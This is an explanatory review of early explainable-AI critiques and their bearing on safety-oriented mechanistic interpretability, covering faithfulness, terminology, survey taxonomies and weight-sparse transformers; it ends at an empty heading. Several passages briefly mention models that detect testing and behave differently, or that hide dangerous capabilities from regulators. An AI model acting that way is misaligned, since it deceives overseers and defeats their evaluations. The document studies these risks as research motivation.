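# Early explainable-AI reviews and critiques, and what safety-oriented interpretability took from them

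## Explainable AI and safety-oriented interpretability: terms and history

Explainable AI is research on making the decisions of machine-learning models understandable to people. Most of it explains single predictions, such as why a model turned down a loan application or which part of a scan led it to report a tumour. These explanations are usually post-hoc, meaning that researchers produce them after training, for a model that wasn't designed to be understandable. Safety-oriented interpretability studies the insides of neural networks to detect, predict or prevent dangerous behaviour, such as deception that does not show in a model's outputs. Its largest branch, mechanistic interpretability, studies a network's internal representations and computations, usually by intervening on them.

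Explainable AI and safety-oriented interpretability both produce pictures, sentences and diagrams meant to explain what a model does, and someone has to decide whether to believe them. Three early papers in explainable AI addressed this problem. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that "interpretability" had no agreed meaning. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted evaluations by whether they involve real people and real tasks. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and found that some popular heat-map explanations hardly changed.

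Researchers who study network internals for safety now face much the same complaints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, lists hand-picked examples and missing baselines among the field's current problems. Which of the early standards did safety researchers adopt, which did they rediscover, and which did they pass over?

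### A small network and the ways of studying it

Suppose a lender uses a network with two *inputs*, an applicant's income in tens of thousands of dollars and the number of late payments on record. The network has two neurons, A and B. Each multiplies the inputs by fixed numbers, the *weights*, adds up the results, and passes on the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. Neuron A computes income minus twice the late payments. Neuron B computes three times the late payments minus income. The values the neurons pass on are their *activations*. A last step applies weights to the activations and gives the *output*, a score of 3A − 2B. The lender approves anyone who scores above zero.

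| Applicant | Income | Late payments | Activation of A | Activation of B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Karl | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

Anyone can work out this network's whole procedure from its six weights. A large language model has billions of weights, and training adjusts them bit by bit until the outputs fit the data, without an engineer choosing any by hand.

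A *feature attribution* gives each input a number for how much it mattered to a prediction. One of the simplest is the gradient, which Adebayo and colleagues write as ∂S/∂x, the rate at which the output S changes as the input x changes slightly. For Rosa, neuron B is off, so the gradient is 3 for income and −6 for late payments. These values hold only close to Rosa's own figures. If the gradient stayed the same, one more late payment would lower her score to 0. Karl's row shows that the score actually falls to −4, because neuron B switches on along the way.

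A *saliency map* is a feature attribution drawn as a heat map over an image or a text, with each pixel or word coloured by its score. Lipton warned that these maps are local, in that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

A *probe* works on activations instead of inputs. The researcher trains a small classifier, often a logistic regression, to predict some property from the activations, such as whether an applicant has more than one late payment. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it.

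Researchers can find out what the network uses by intervening on it. In *ablation*, they remove an input or an internal component by replacing its value, for example with zero or an average, and measure how the output changes. Setting neuron A to zero lowers Rosa's score from 6 to 0. Setting neuron B to zero leaves Rosa's score unchanged, because B was already at zero for her application, but raises Karl's from −4 to 0. Whether B appears important therefore depends on which application the researcher tests.

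*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of the network into another. Copying Rosa's value for neuron A into Karl's run raises Karl's score from −4 to 2, which is 6 of the 10 points between their scores. Copying her value for neuron B instead raises it by the other 4. In a real model, the contributions rarely add up exactly to the difference. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field's vocabulary, traces the technique's first use on neural networks to two papers from 2020.

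A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers say carries out one behaviour. For applicants with good records, neuron A and its connections would count as a circuit for the lender's score. The standard example in language models, which Barez and colleagues also use, is a circuit that continues repeated text. Given the sequence A B C A B, a model should predict C. In a small two-layer model, one attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) marks each position with the word that came before it. A head in the next layer uses those marks to find the position just after the earlier B, which holds C, and the model predicts C.

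Neurons in large models are seldom as tidy as A and B. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, and this is the difficulty that *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs) are meant to get around. An SAE is a small extra network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where h is the original activation vector, z holds the strength of each dictionary entry, and D turns z back into an approximation of h. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second pushes most entries of z to zero, and λ sets the balance. Researchers call each dictionary entry a *latent*, and they often read it as a concept after looking at the texts that activate it most. Nothing in the formula rewards a latent for meaning something to a person, though, so the reading needs evidence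 of its own.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

All of these methods can produce results that look right but are wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece on natural language processing, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished two properties that earlier papers had often conflated. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people. *Faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction.

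Their example is a hypothetical system whose heat maps over text help users but are false by design. It highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users do better at their task because they put more trust in answers that come with sensible-looking maps.

Lipton discusses a less contrived case, in which a second model was attached to a game-playing agent to put the agent's strategy into words. The second model was trained on explanations from human players. Its training therefore rewarded explanations that sounded like a person's, whether or not they matched the actual basis for the agent's moves.

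Jacovi and Goldberg concluded from this that human judgement should play no part in tests of faithfulness. People can't tell whether an explanation matches a model's reasoning unless they already know the reasoning, and then they wouldn't need the explanation. Better performance by users doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful either, as the punctuation example shows. This position is compatible with that of Doshi-Velez and Kim, who wanted more experiments with people, because such experiments measure whether an explanation helps users rather than whether it is true of the model. A thorough evaluation would need to cover both.

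How much it matters whether an explanation is faithful depends on how someone uses it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because with no explanation the judge would at least know that the grounds were missing. A safety team that clears a model for release because its internals "look honest" is in roughly the same position as the judge.

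Testing faithfulness directly is hard, because nobody has the model's true reasoning written down to compare against. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests leaned on three assumptions, usually unstated:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is then unfaithful.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Explanations that jump about between near-identical inputs then count against a method.
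- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently. Researchers can then delete the parts with the highest scores and check that the prediction changes.

All three are open to objection. The lender's network violates the last one, because a second late payment lowers Rosa's score by 10 points but would lower the score of an applicant with an income of 10 by only 6. The first has a more serious problem, at least for safety work. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical behaviour may run on radically different computations, one using sound features and the other brittle shortcuts. Safety researchers look inside models in large part because of this possibility, so they can hardly accept a test that rules it out.

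Jacovi and Goldberg also thought the field was wasting effort on using counterexamples to show that particular methods were not faithful. Any explanation simplifies, so it will always differ from the model on some inputs. They asked instead for degrees of faithfulness, perhaps for a given model and task or a given region of inputs, so that researchers could call a method faithful enough for some use.

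Safety researchers moved in this direction. Barez and colleagues describe several recent measures that score a circuit's faithfulness on a continuous scale. But they also complain that researchers take more care to show that their outputs are understandable than that they are faithful, which is similar to the 2020 complaint.

### Two research communities

Explainable AI developed around decisions about individual people. In an often-cited cautionary example from medicine, Rich Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 on a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia. The model assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma because such patients in the data had received more aggressive treatment and so died less often. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have taken away the treatment that kept them alive. This problem can be found by examining what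 the model learned, but not by measuring its accuracy on past records.

Credit scoring, criminal justice and the law also motivated interest in interpretability. Lipton notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, cited interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression, a simple statistical model, for its scores. Courts were using software to predict reoffending. In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote that European Union rules would, by the following year, require algorithms that "significantly affect" users to provide an explanation, which people called the "right to explanation". Lipton doubted that anyone knew what such an explanation should look like, or how to prove one correct and "not merely appeasing".

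The field then grew very fast. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched the Web of Science database and found two works on "explainable artificial intelligence" from 2017 and 22 from 2018, with rapid growth afterwards. The count for "interpretable machine learning" rose from 4 in 2014 to 960 in 2024. Their search for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning" found only 23 publications for 2024. That figure certainly undercounts the work, much of which appeared on blogs and forums that the database doesn't index, but it gives an idea of how little was published where explainable-AI researchers would read it.

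Safety-oriented interpretability started with work on images. In 2015, Alexander Mordvintsev, Chris Olah and Mike Tyka at Google altered pictures step by step to raise the activations of chosen neurons, and dog faces spread across the results. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah and colleagues applied a more developed version of the technique to an image classifier. Google Research's announcement of the article describes the results as progressing through the layers from edges to textures, then patterns, then parts of objects. Interpretability research had not yet split in any significant way, and *Feature Visualization* presents feature visualization and attribution as the two main threads of a single young field.

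The early critics knew some of this work and some of the safety literature. Lipton describes the 2015 dog-face experiment in a survey of post-hoc methods. In the first paragraph of their 2017 paper, Doshi-Velez and Kim list safety among the things that accuracy fails to measure, and cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda that Olah wrote with Dario Amodei and others. They then argue that complex systems need explanations partly because nobody can list every scenario in which such a system may fail. Barez and colleagues made a similar case in 2026 for looking inside language models. They add that a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, a possibility the 2017 paper does not mention.

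The lines of research separated in 2020, when Olah and colleagues, by then at OpenAI, published *Zoom In*. It proposed that networks contain meaningful features, that interpretable circuits connect them, and that similar features and circuits recur in different models. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for this programme. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the term was meant to distinguish circuits research from saliency methods, which were then losing credibility. The critiques they cite include the one by Adebayo and colleagues. Doubts about saliency methods thus helped define the new field, if only by identifying methods it would avoid.

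In 2021 the project moved to language models, after several of its researchers had left for Anthropic, another AI company. A community within computational linguistics was already studying the internals of language models and had held its own workshop since 2018. Most of the newcomers came from outside that community. Many came from outside machine learning altogether, drawn by the argument that advanced AI could be an existential threat and that understanding it would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 the newcomers published mainly on blogs and forums, and a few argued against publishing at all because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities.

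Sparse autoencoders became the community's main tool in 2023, and by mid-2024 researchers were using them to extract millions of latents from large models. Researchers had also returned to gradients, because patching every connection in a large model one at a time is slow. They estimate the effect of each patch by multiplying a gradient by the difference between two activations. This is feature attribution applied to internal components instead of pixels, and Saphra and Wiegreffe count it among the field's ordinary tools. The tests that critics devised for saliency maps therefore also apply to part of mechanistic interpretability.

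## What "interpretability" and "mechanistic" mean

Testing whether a model is interpretable requires a definition of the word, but Lipton found that few of the machine-learning papers that used it gave one. Lipton reasoned that either everyone agreed on an unwritten definition, or the term was ill-defined and claims about it had "a quasi-scientific character". The second seemed more likely, because the papers gave different reasons for wanting interpretability and different accounts of what would provide it.

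### Five reasons for wanting interpretability

The usual measures of a model compare its predictions with the right answers. Someone who also asks for an interpretation must want something those measures leave out. An employer, for instance, wants hiring decisions to be productive, ethical and legal, but can't easily turn ethics or legality into a number to train a model on. Lipton sorted what people wanted from interpretations into five aims.

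Many papers gave *trust* as a reason for wanting interpretability, but that word is itself vague. If it means confidence that a model performs well, then a high accuracy score is enough and interpretability adds nothing. If it means being comfortable handing over control, it matters which cases the model gets wrong. People lose nothing by handing control to a model that fails only where they would also fail, but they still need to supervise one that fails on cases they find easy.

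Other researchers hoped to learn about *causality*. A model that links smoking to lung cancer gives scientists a hypothesis to test, though an unobserved factor could always be causing both.

*Transferability* means that a model keeps working when conditions change. Lipton's example was the pneumonia model, whose low risk estimate for asthma patients would become wrong once a hospital acted on it and withdrew their extra treatment. Credit scores have a similar weakness, because borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before, which makes them no more likely to repay. Safety researchers' main worry, that a model may behave well in tests and badly afterwards, is also a transferability problem.

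*Informativeness* matters when a person makes the final decision. A diagnostic model could show a doctor similar past cases, which may help even if the doctor learns nothing about how the model works.

The last aim is *fair and ethical decision-making*. A model's accuracy on past records doesn't show whether its predictions of reoffending discriminate by race. People may also want to contest a decision. Lipton argued that this requires explanations that make claims people could prove false, and a way to change the decision if they do. Little of the published work dealt with this.

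### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

Lipton divided the proposed ways of meeting these aims into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what other information users can get from it. He distinguished three kinds of transparency.

A model has *simulatability* if a person can take the input and the weights and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The lender's two-neuron network easily meets this standard. Size matters more here than the type of model, and it can mean either the size of the whole model or the number of steps in one prediction. A decision tree 20 yes-or-no questions deep can have over a million endpoints, which is too many for a person to take in, but anyone could follow a single prediction through its 20 steps.

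*Decomposability* requires every input, weight and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. One branch of a medical decision tree might stand for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Lipton warned that intuitive-looking weights can still be fragile, and gave flu vaccination as an example. Suppose that 80 of 100 old people and 20 of 100 young people have had the vaccine. Flu infects 30% of the vaccinated and 50% of the unvaccinated among the old, and 5% and 10% among the young. Overall, 25% of vaccinated people catch flu but only 18% of unvaccinated people do, so a linear model whose only input is vaccination status gives it a positive weight. Adding age as a second input makes that weight negative.

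*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on unseen data. Deep learning had no such guarantee. Lipton pointed out that people don't have any of these three kinds of transparency either.

Post-hoc explanations come in four kinds:

- *Text*, such as a recommendation system that explains a suggested product with words from its reviews.
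- *Visualisation*, such as a two-dimensional plot in which inputs that the network represents similarly appear close together.
- *Local explanations*, which cover one prediction at a time. Saliency maps belong here, and so do simple linear models that researchers fit to a complex model's behaviour around a single input.
- *Examples*, such as the past tumours whose activations most resemble those for the current scan.

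To the extent that people are interpretable, it is in this post-hoc sense. A person may make a decision by one process and explain it by another.

### How Lipton's conclusions have held up

Lipton's best-known conclusion was that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep networks. This is right, because a linear model with thousands of inputs isn't simulatable and one with heavily engineered inputs isn't decomposable. But Lipton overrated the decomposability of deep networks, arguing that they often had an advantage because they work on raw inputs such as pixels, which are intuitively meaningful. The definition of decomposability also covers weights and calculations, which are much harder to explain. For example, Olah and colleagues found a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

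Lipton also argued that transparency can conflict with other goals. For example, building a simple model to win doctors' trust may lead to worse health care. Later work on concept bottleneck models supports this. These models have to pass their calculations through a list of concepts that people chose beforehand, and according to Barez and colleagues, they often lose accuracy when the list leaves something out. Newer versions let extra information through the bottleneck, which restores the accuracy but makes the model less transparent. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people can interpret only models designed to be understood, and can merely explain the rest. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that this position has become less popular, partly because models designed this way often perform worse.

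Lipton also concluded that post-hoc explanations can mislead, especially when developers tune them to satisfy users. He compared them to university admissions, where officials have disguised discrimination by citing "leadership" or "originality". This warning is sound but too narrow, because it leaves out intrinsically interpretable models. Lipton thought researchers could show transparency directly, but *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) points out that researchers have taken faithfulness for granted in work on these models too. For example, a unit in a concept bottleneck may carry information unrelated to its label.

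Lipton asked researchers to give a specific definition of interpretability whenever they make a claim about it. In papers on post-hoc methods, he also asked them to state an objective and show that the method achieves it.

### Sparse autoencoders, circuits and chains of thought

An early summary of Lipton's argument appeared in *What is interpretability*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research. The post borrowed his division between transparency and post-hoc explanation. It noted that simulatability is a difficult standard for superhuman AI, because presumably no person could simulate such a system. It also added an aim that Lipton's list lacks, persuading people that a model has some property whether or not it does. The post suggested that some saliency methods served this aim by accident, and that alignment researchers should avoid that aim.

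Lipton's categories fit the newer methods only partly. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) after the model, so it is post-hoc, and they usually label a latent by reading the texts that activate it most, which is close to explanation by example. They hope to achieve decomposability, which would require an intuitive explanation of every part of the model. But the labels describe only pieces of an approximate copy of the activations, and the model's weights remain unexplained. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) also concludes that the latents in prominent demonstrations may not be representative, and that many others don't map cleanly onto human concepts.

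A circuit comes closer to transparency because it describes how a calculation runs. A person can follow the two-head circuit for repeated text step by step. Olah and colleagues went further with a family of curve-detecting neurons in their image classifier. They set all the weights of a replacement by hand, using only their understanding of the circuit, and it behaved much like the original. This is good evidence of simulatability, but only for one behaviour, whereas Lipton's definition covers the entire model at once.

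A chain of thought, the text that a language model writes before its final answer, looks like a text explanation. Unlike Lipton's examples, it comes before the answer, and the model computes the answer partly from it. If changing a written step changes the answer, the text is part of the calculation and gives the model some decomposability. If the answer stays the same whatever the text contains, the text is a post-hoc explanation, even though it comes before the answer. In either case, the calculation that produced each written step remains opaque. So "the model explains its reasoning" is the kind of claim that Lipton wanted researchers to qualify.

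### "Mechanistic", "feature" and "concept"

The field's own name is no better defined. Saphra and Wiegreffe found four senses of "mechanistic interpretability":

- *Narrow technical*: research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network that explain how it gets from input to output.
- *Broad technical*: any research that describes a model's internals, including its activations or weights.
- *Narrow cultural*: any research by members of the mechanistic interpretability community.
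- *Broad cultural*: any research on AI interpretability, especially of language models.

If a computational linguist from outside that community trains a probe to find grammatical categories in a model's activations, the work is mechanistic in both broad senses but in neither narrow one. If the linguist then ablates the direction the probe found and the model's grammar gets worse, the work becomes mechanistic in the narrow technical sense too. It still isn't mechanistic in the narrow cultural sense, which depends on who did the work.

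Some researchers want an even stricter definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Most early work would not meet it. For example, the account of the circuit for repeated text would also have to explain how the model detects the repetition and how it turns what it finds into a prediction.

Saphra and Wiegreffe think the drift to the broad technical sense may have been inevitable. The first explicit definition, from 2021, compared the research to reverse engineering compiled software but did not specify which methods would count. They think it was perhaps less inevitable that the term then came to label the work of a community. In his popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda avoided a technical definition and wrote that the field "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. He classed activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited with the technique.

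Barez and colleagues complain that the literature uses "concept", "feature" and "mechanistic interpretability" inconsistently, so that papers under the same heading support very different conclusions. For example, showing that an intervention changes a behaviour is a much weaker result than identifying the mechanism behind it. For their own survey, they require both engagement with a model's internals and causal claims backed by interventions, but their formal definition mentions only the examination of internal computations, which is the broad technical sense. They are also inconsistent about "feature", which they describe as a representation of a "human-interpretable concept" after allowing for concepts that people can't name.

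Three papers from early 2026 use the word "feature" differently. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) says it may refer to a neuron, a direction in activation space, an entry in an SAE's dictionary or a node in a circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), a feature is a pattern in the input data that a layer encodes, rather than a part of the model.

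Philosophers commonly distinguish the *vehicle* of a representation, which is the internal state that does the representing, from its *content*, which is what that state represents. In the lender's network, neuron A is a vehicle, and its content might be something like "can afford the loan". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends that interpretability researchers adopt the distinction because it separates what a model represents from which internal states do the representing.

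### Loose terms in a young science

One dispute over words concerned the "linear representation hypothesis". In 2022, researchers at Anthropic called a representation linear if features correspond to directions, so that the activations for two features are a sum:

x₁W₁ + x₂W₂

where each W is a feature's direction and each x is its strength. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) took the hypothesis to mean that every feature is one-dimensional, and presented evidence of features that need several dimensions. Two months later, Chris Olah conceded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the definition had conflated two claims. One was that features are one-dimensional. The other was that they behave linearly, meaning that they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. A multi-dimensional feature can do both, and Olah thought that most work in the field could adapt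 to such features easily. If features didn't combine and scale in this way, it would be "back to the drawing board". The critics' paper later appeared under a more precise title, as Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*.

Olah concluded that definitions "can and should change and be fluid in research", and recommended *Proofs and Refutations*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos's book on how mathematical definitions evolve. *Zoom In* had made a similar argument in 2020 with the example of Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Biologists kept two, but the third was badly wrong. The linear case fits this view well, because a counterexample to a loose hypothesis soon led to a more precise one.

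*EIS II*, a forum post from a series on interpretability for engineers, goes further and gives up on defining interpretability. It describes two hypothetical researchers working on a real failure from 2015, when Google's image software labelled Black people as gorillas. One painstakingly works out a detailed account of the neurons involved, but an edit based on that account introduces new errors. The other notices that the training data contains few Black people and mostly fixes the problem by adding more images of them. On this view, researchers should judge interpretability tools against every other way of improving a model, regardless of what the tools are called.

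This works when the goal is clear and people can see whether they have reached it, but it helps less when they disagree about what an experiment showed. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a dispute over patching a single direction in a model's activations. One group called the result an "illusion" if the direction came to matter only because of the intervention. Another replied that such effects are informative because they follow naturally from how a model arranges its representations. An earlier debate, over whether attention patterns explain a language model's predictions, was partly about whether an explanation has to be faithful by definition.

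Lie detection is a harder case. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and described this as extracting the model's "internal belief". The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that existing probes generalised poorly, and argued that information counts as a belief only if the system uses it to produce fitting behaviour. Williams and colleagues recount that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then built new datasets to address the first objection and ran interventions to address the second.

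This is the best evidence Williams and colleagues give that philosophy can help, because it changed which experiments researchers ran. Another example is introspection research, where early studies measured only whether models' reports about themselves were accurate. A model could infer accurate answers from general knowledge about language models, so philosophers proposed controls, and a later study tested whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model trained on its outputs. Williams and colleagues, most of whom worked at a centre for the philosophy of AI, admit that such exchanges are still exceptions.

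They also question the assumption that a network has one true set of parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without treating any one level as the real one, so researchers might judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and control.

Deception raises both conceptual and ethical problems. Philosophers usually define it as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief, which rules out jokes, role play and honest mistakes. It is disputed whether language models have intentions. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that hold back information. One hides dangerous capabilities from regulators, another withholds public figures' home addresses, and a third declines to diagnose chest pain and sends the user to emergency care. A detector that looks only for concealment might flag all three, but developers would want to remove only the first.

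## Survey taxonomies and their reuse in safety reviews

By 2018, researchers had published so many ways of explaining models that surveys of explainable AI had to sort them into types. Most surveys use some version of four distinctions:

- *Built-in or post-hoc*. With a built-in method, developers design or train the model so that people can follow it. Surveys also call such methods intrinsic or ante-hoc. A post-hoc method explains a model after training. Lipton's division between transparency and post-hoc explanation is close to this one.
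- *Local or global*. A local explanation covers one prediction, and a global one covers the model's behaviour in general.
- *Model-agnostic or model-specific*. A model-agnostic method needs only inputs and outputs, so it works on any model. A model-specific method relies on particular parts of a model, such as its gradients.
- *Form of output*. An explanation may be a heat map, a rule, a sentence, a similar past case or a simpler model.

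Riccardo Guidotti and colleagues organized their 2018 survey by the kind of problem a method solves. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, in *Explaining Explanations* (2018), describe its four groups as explaining a whole model, explaining a single outcome, inspecting a model, and designing a transparent one. In a widely cited 2020 survey, Alejandro Barredo Arrieta and colleagues kept Lipton's three kinds of transparency for built-in methods and sorted post-hoc methods mainly by form of output.

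Gilpin and colleagues preferred to sort methods by what they explain. Explanations of *processing* cover why a particular input leads to a particular output, much like a record of the steps a program ran. Explanations of *representation* cover what information the network contains, like a description of a program's data structures. *Explanation-producing* systems, the third group, are designed to make their own behaviour easier to understand.

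Few of the methods surveyed dealt with representation. The reviewers thought this was because such methods are hard to evaluate, since user studies often don't suit them and adding or removing a representation to see what changes is difficult. Safety researchers later concentrated on these methods.

The survey also describes a trade-off between simplicity and completeness, its term for how accurately an explanation describes the system. A more complete explanation lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. Publishing every weight would be perfectly complete, but nobody could read the result. Gilpin and colleagues therefore wanted researchers to judge a method across the range from simple to detailed explanations. They considered it unethical to win trust with a simplified description if users can't understand its limitations.

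### Two methods that fit the scheme and one that doesn't

LIME, a popular method from 2016, is one of the post-hoc methods that fit a simple linear model around a single input. Suppose an analyst uses it on Rosa, the applicant to the two-neuron lender, who has an income of 4 and one late payment. The analyst runs the network on nine similar applicants, with incomes of 3, 4 or 5 and zero, one or two late payments, and fits a linear formula to the nine scores. (LIME would also give more weight to the applicants most like Rosa, which this example leaves out.)

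In the fitted formula, each unit of income adds about 3.2 points and each late payment subtracts 7.5. The gradient gave 3 and −6 because it did not include the effect of neuron B. The formula makes the right decision for all nine applicants, although its scores are off by up to 1.5 points. Gilpin and colleagues liked such stand-in models because researchers can measure how complex they are and how closely they match the original.

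As an example of a built-in method, suppose the lender replaces the network with one rule that approves anyone whose income is more than 2.4 times their number of late payments. People can check the rule as a whole or apply it to a single applicant.

Attention is harder to classify. An attention head in a language model gives each earlier position in the text a weight that determines how much information the head takes from it. Researchers can draw these weights as a heat map.

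| Distinction | LIME | The lender's rule | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in or post-hoc | Post-hoc | Built-in | Part of the model, but researchers interpret them after training |
| Local or global | Local | Both | Local |
| Model-agnostic or model-specific | Model-agnostic | Model-specific | Model-specific |
| Form of output | Small linear model | Rule | Heat map over text |

Gilpin and colleagues counted attention networks as explanation-producing because the weights directly show which information passes through, though they noted that nobody trains these weights to be readable. Nearly all of today's large language models use attention, so this scheme would class them as explanation-producing, even though they are the standard example of opaque models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that attention patterns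 can often be misleading. The built-in category needs to distinguish having one readable part from being understandable as a whole.

### Rudin's argument for built-in models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018; journal version 2019) argued that the choice between built-in and post-hoc methods matters a great deal. Where decisions seriously affect people, she wanted developers to build models that people can understand instead of trying to explain opaque ones.

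The logical part of the argument is that a post-hoc explanation that differs from the model is wrong in some cases, and one that always matches the model could replace it. For example, the 2.4 rule makes the same decisions as the lender's network for every possible applicant, so a lender who discovered the rule would no longer need the network.

The other part is empirical, and its best-known example is COMPAS, commercial software that American courts have used to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. A 2016 investigation found its predictions unreliable and racially biased. Rudin pointed to a model made of three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences. On data from one Florida county, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which can use more than 130 factors.

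*The Secrets of Machine Learning*, a guide from 2019, suggests why people use opaque models. The field grew up around low-stakes tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing advertisements, and the guide reports that most users of machine learning never try to build an interpretable model. One of its examples is from the 2018 California wildfires, when Google replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model.

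COMPAS and the air quality model were both trade secrets, which is a different problem from complexity. The guide's definition of a "black box" includes both secret models and complex ones. Publishing a secret model would let outsiders check it if it were simple, but would help much less if it were a network with billions of weights.

Rudin proposed that nobody should use a black box for high-stakes decisions unless they can prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. The 2021 survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* restates this rule and predicts that it would rarely, if ever, allow black boxes in these settings.

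Other researchers think that accuracy and interpretability usually conflict. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, rank types of model by both and find that the more accurate types are generally harder to interpret. They add that simple models remain competitive on simpler problems. This is compatible with the COMPAS result, because a short list of rules can do well on a table with a few meaningful columns, such as age and past offences.

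When Rudin was writing, nobody knew how to build an interpretable model that could hold a conversation or write software, so safety researchers who wanted to understand language models had to study opaque ones. This is still the main reply to her argument. Barez and colleagues expect post-hoc analysis to remain important in the medium term because companies still deploy conventional networks with no built-in interpretability.

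The lack of a known interpretable alternative to language models justifies studying them, but it doesn't justify relying on them under Rudin's rule, which puts the burden of proof on whoever uses the model. An alternative may exist that nobody has found. Applied strictly, the rule would keep language models out of high-stakes decisions altogether.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Some researchers have tried to design language models that are easier to understand. An early attempt changed the neurons' activation function. More neurons then responded to only one concept each, but *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) reports that other neurons became harder to interpret.

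A more promising approach is to remove most of a network's connections. In a conventional, or dense, network, each neuron connects to all or most of the neurons in the next layer, so tracing what affects a neuron is laborious. The idea of removing connections is old, and *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reports that in some cases it can shrink a network almost a hundredfold with little or no loss of performance. The remaining connections are simpler to analyse, but two of the studies the paper cites found that individual neurons were no easier to interpret.

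In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues trained language models while forcing most of the weights to be zero. They gave the models simple tasks, such as closing a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while it still performed well, and treated what remained as the circuit.

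The circuit for quotation marks is short enough to describe in full. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head later finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching closing mark.

Averaged over the tasks, the circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models that were about equally good at predicting text. This matching matters because a sparse model that had learned less might also have had smaller circuits. When the researchers deleted each circuit and left the rest of the model intact, performance on the task dropped severely. They could make a circuit as accurate as they liked by including more connections, the same trade-off between simplicity and completeness that Gilpin and colleagues described in 2018.

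For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits clearer but the predictions worse. Larger models recover some of the lost capability, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas large language models have billions. These models are not yet an alternative to the ones companies deploy by Rudin's test, which requires similar accuracy.

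Sparse models could still be useful in two ways, one of which is to connect them to existing models. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model jointly with "bridges", which are linear maps that convert its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. If the two models compute things in similar ways, researchers could study a behaviour in the sparse one and apply what they learn to the dense one. The dense model stays as opaque as before, so any explanation this produces is post-hoc and needs its own test of faithfulness.

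The other approach is to explain weights individually. Most circuit research explains one behaviour at a time, but the same weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested whether single weights have a meaning that people can describe. It used a sparse model trained on code, a pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and a conventional model, Pythia-70m, as a control. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models were interpretable. This brings the sparse models closer to Lipton's decomposability, which covers weights as well as inputs.

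Weight-sparse models also blur the distinction between built-in and post-hoc methods, because the sparsity is built in but researchers still have to find and interpret the circuits after training. Barez and colleagues separate these models from concept bottleneck models, though people often group the two together. A list of concepts is a semantic constraint, whereas sparsity is a structural one that lets the model develop its own concepts. Barez and colleagues suggest that structural constraints may suit safety work better, since the dangerous failures may be ones that nobody thought to list.

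### How four safety reviews sort methods

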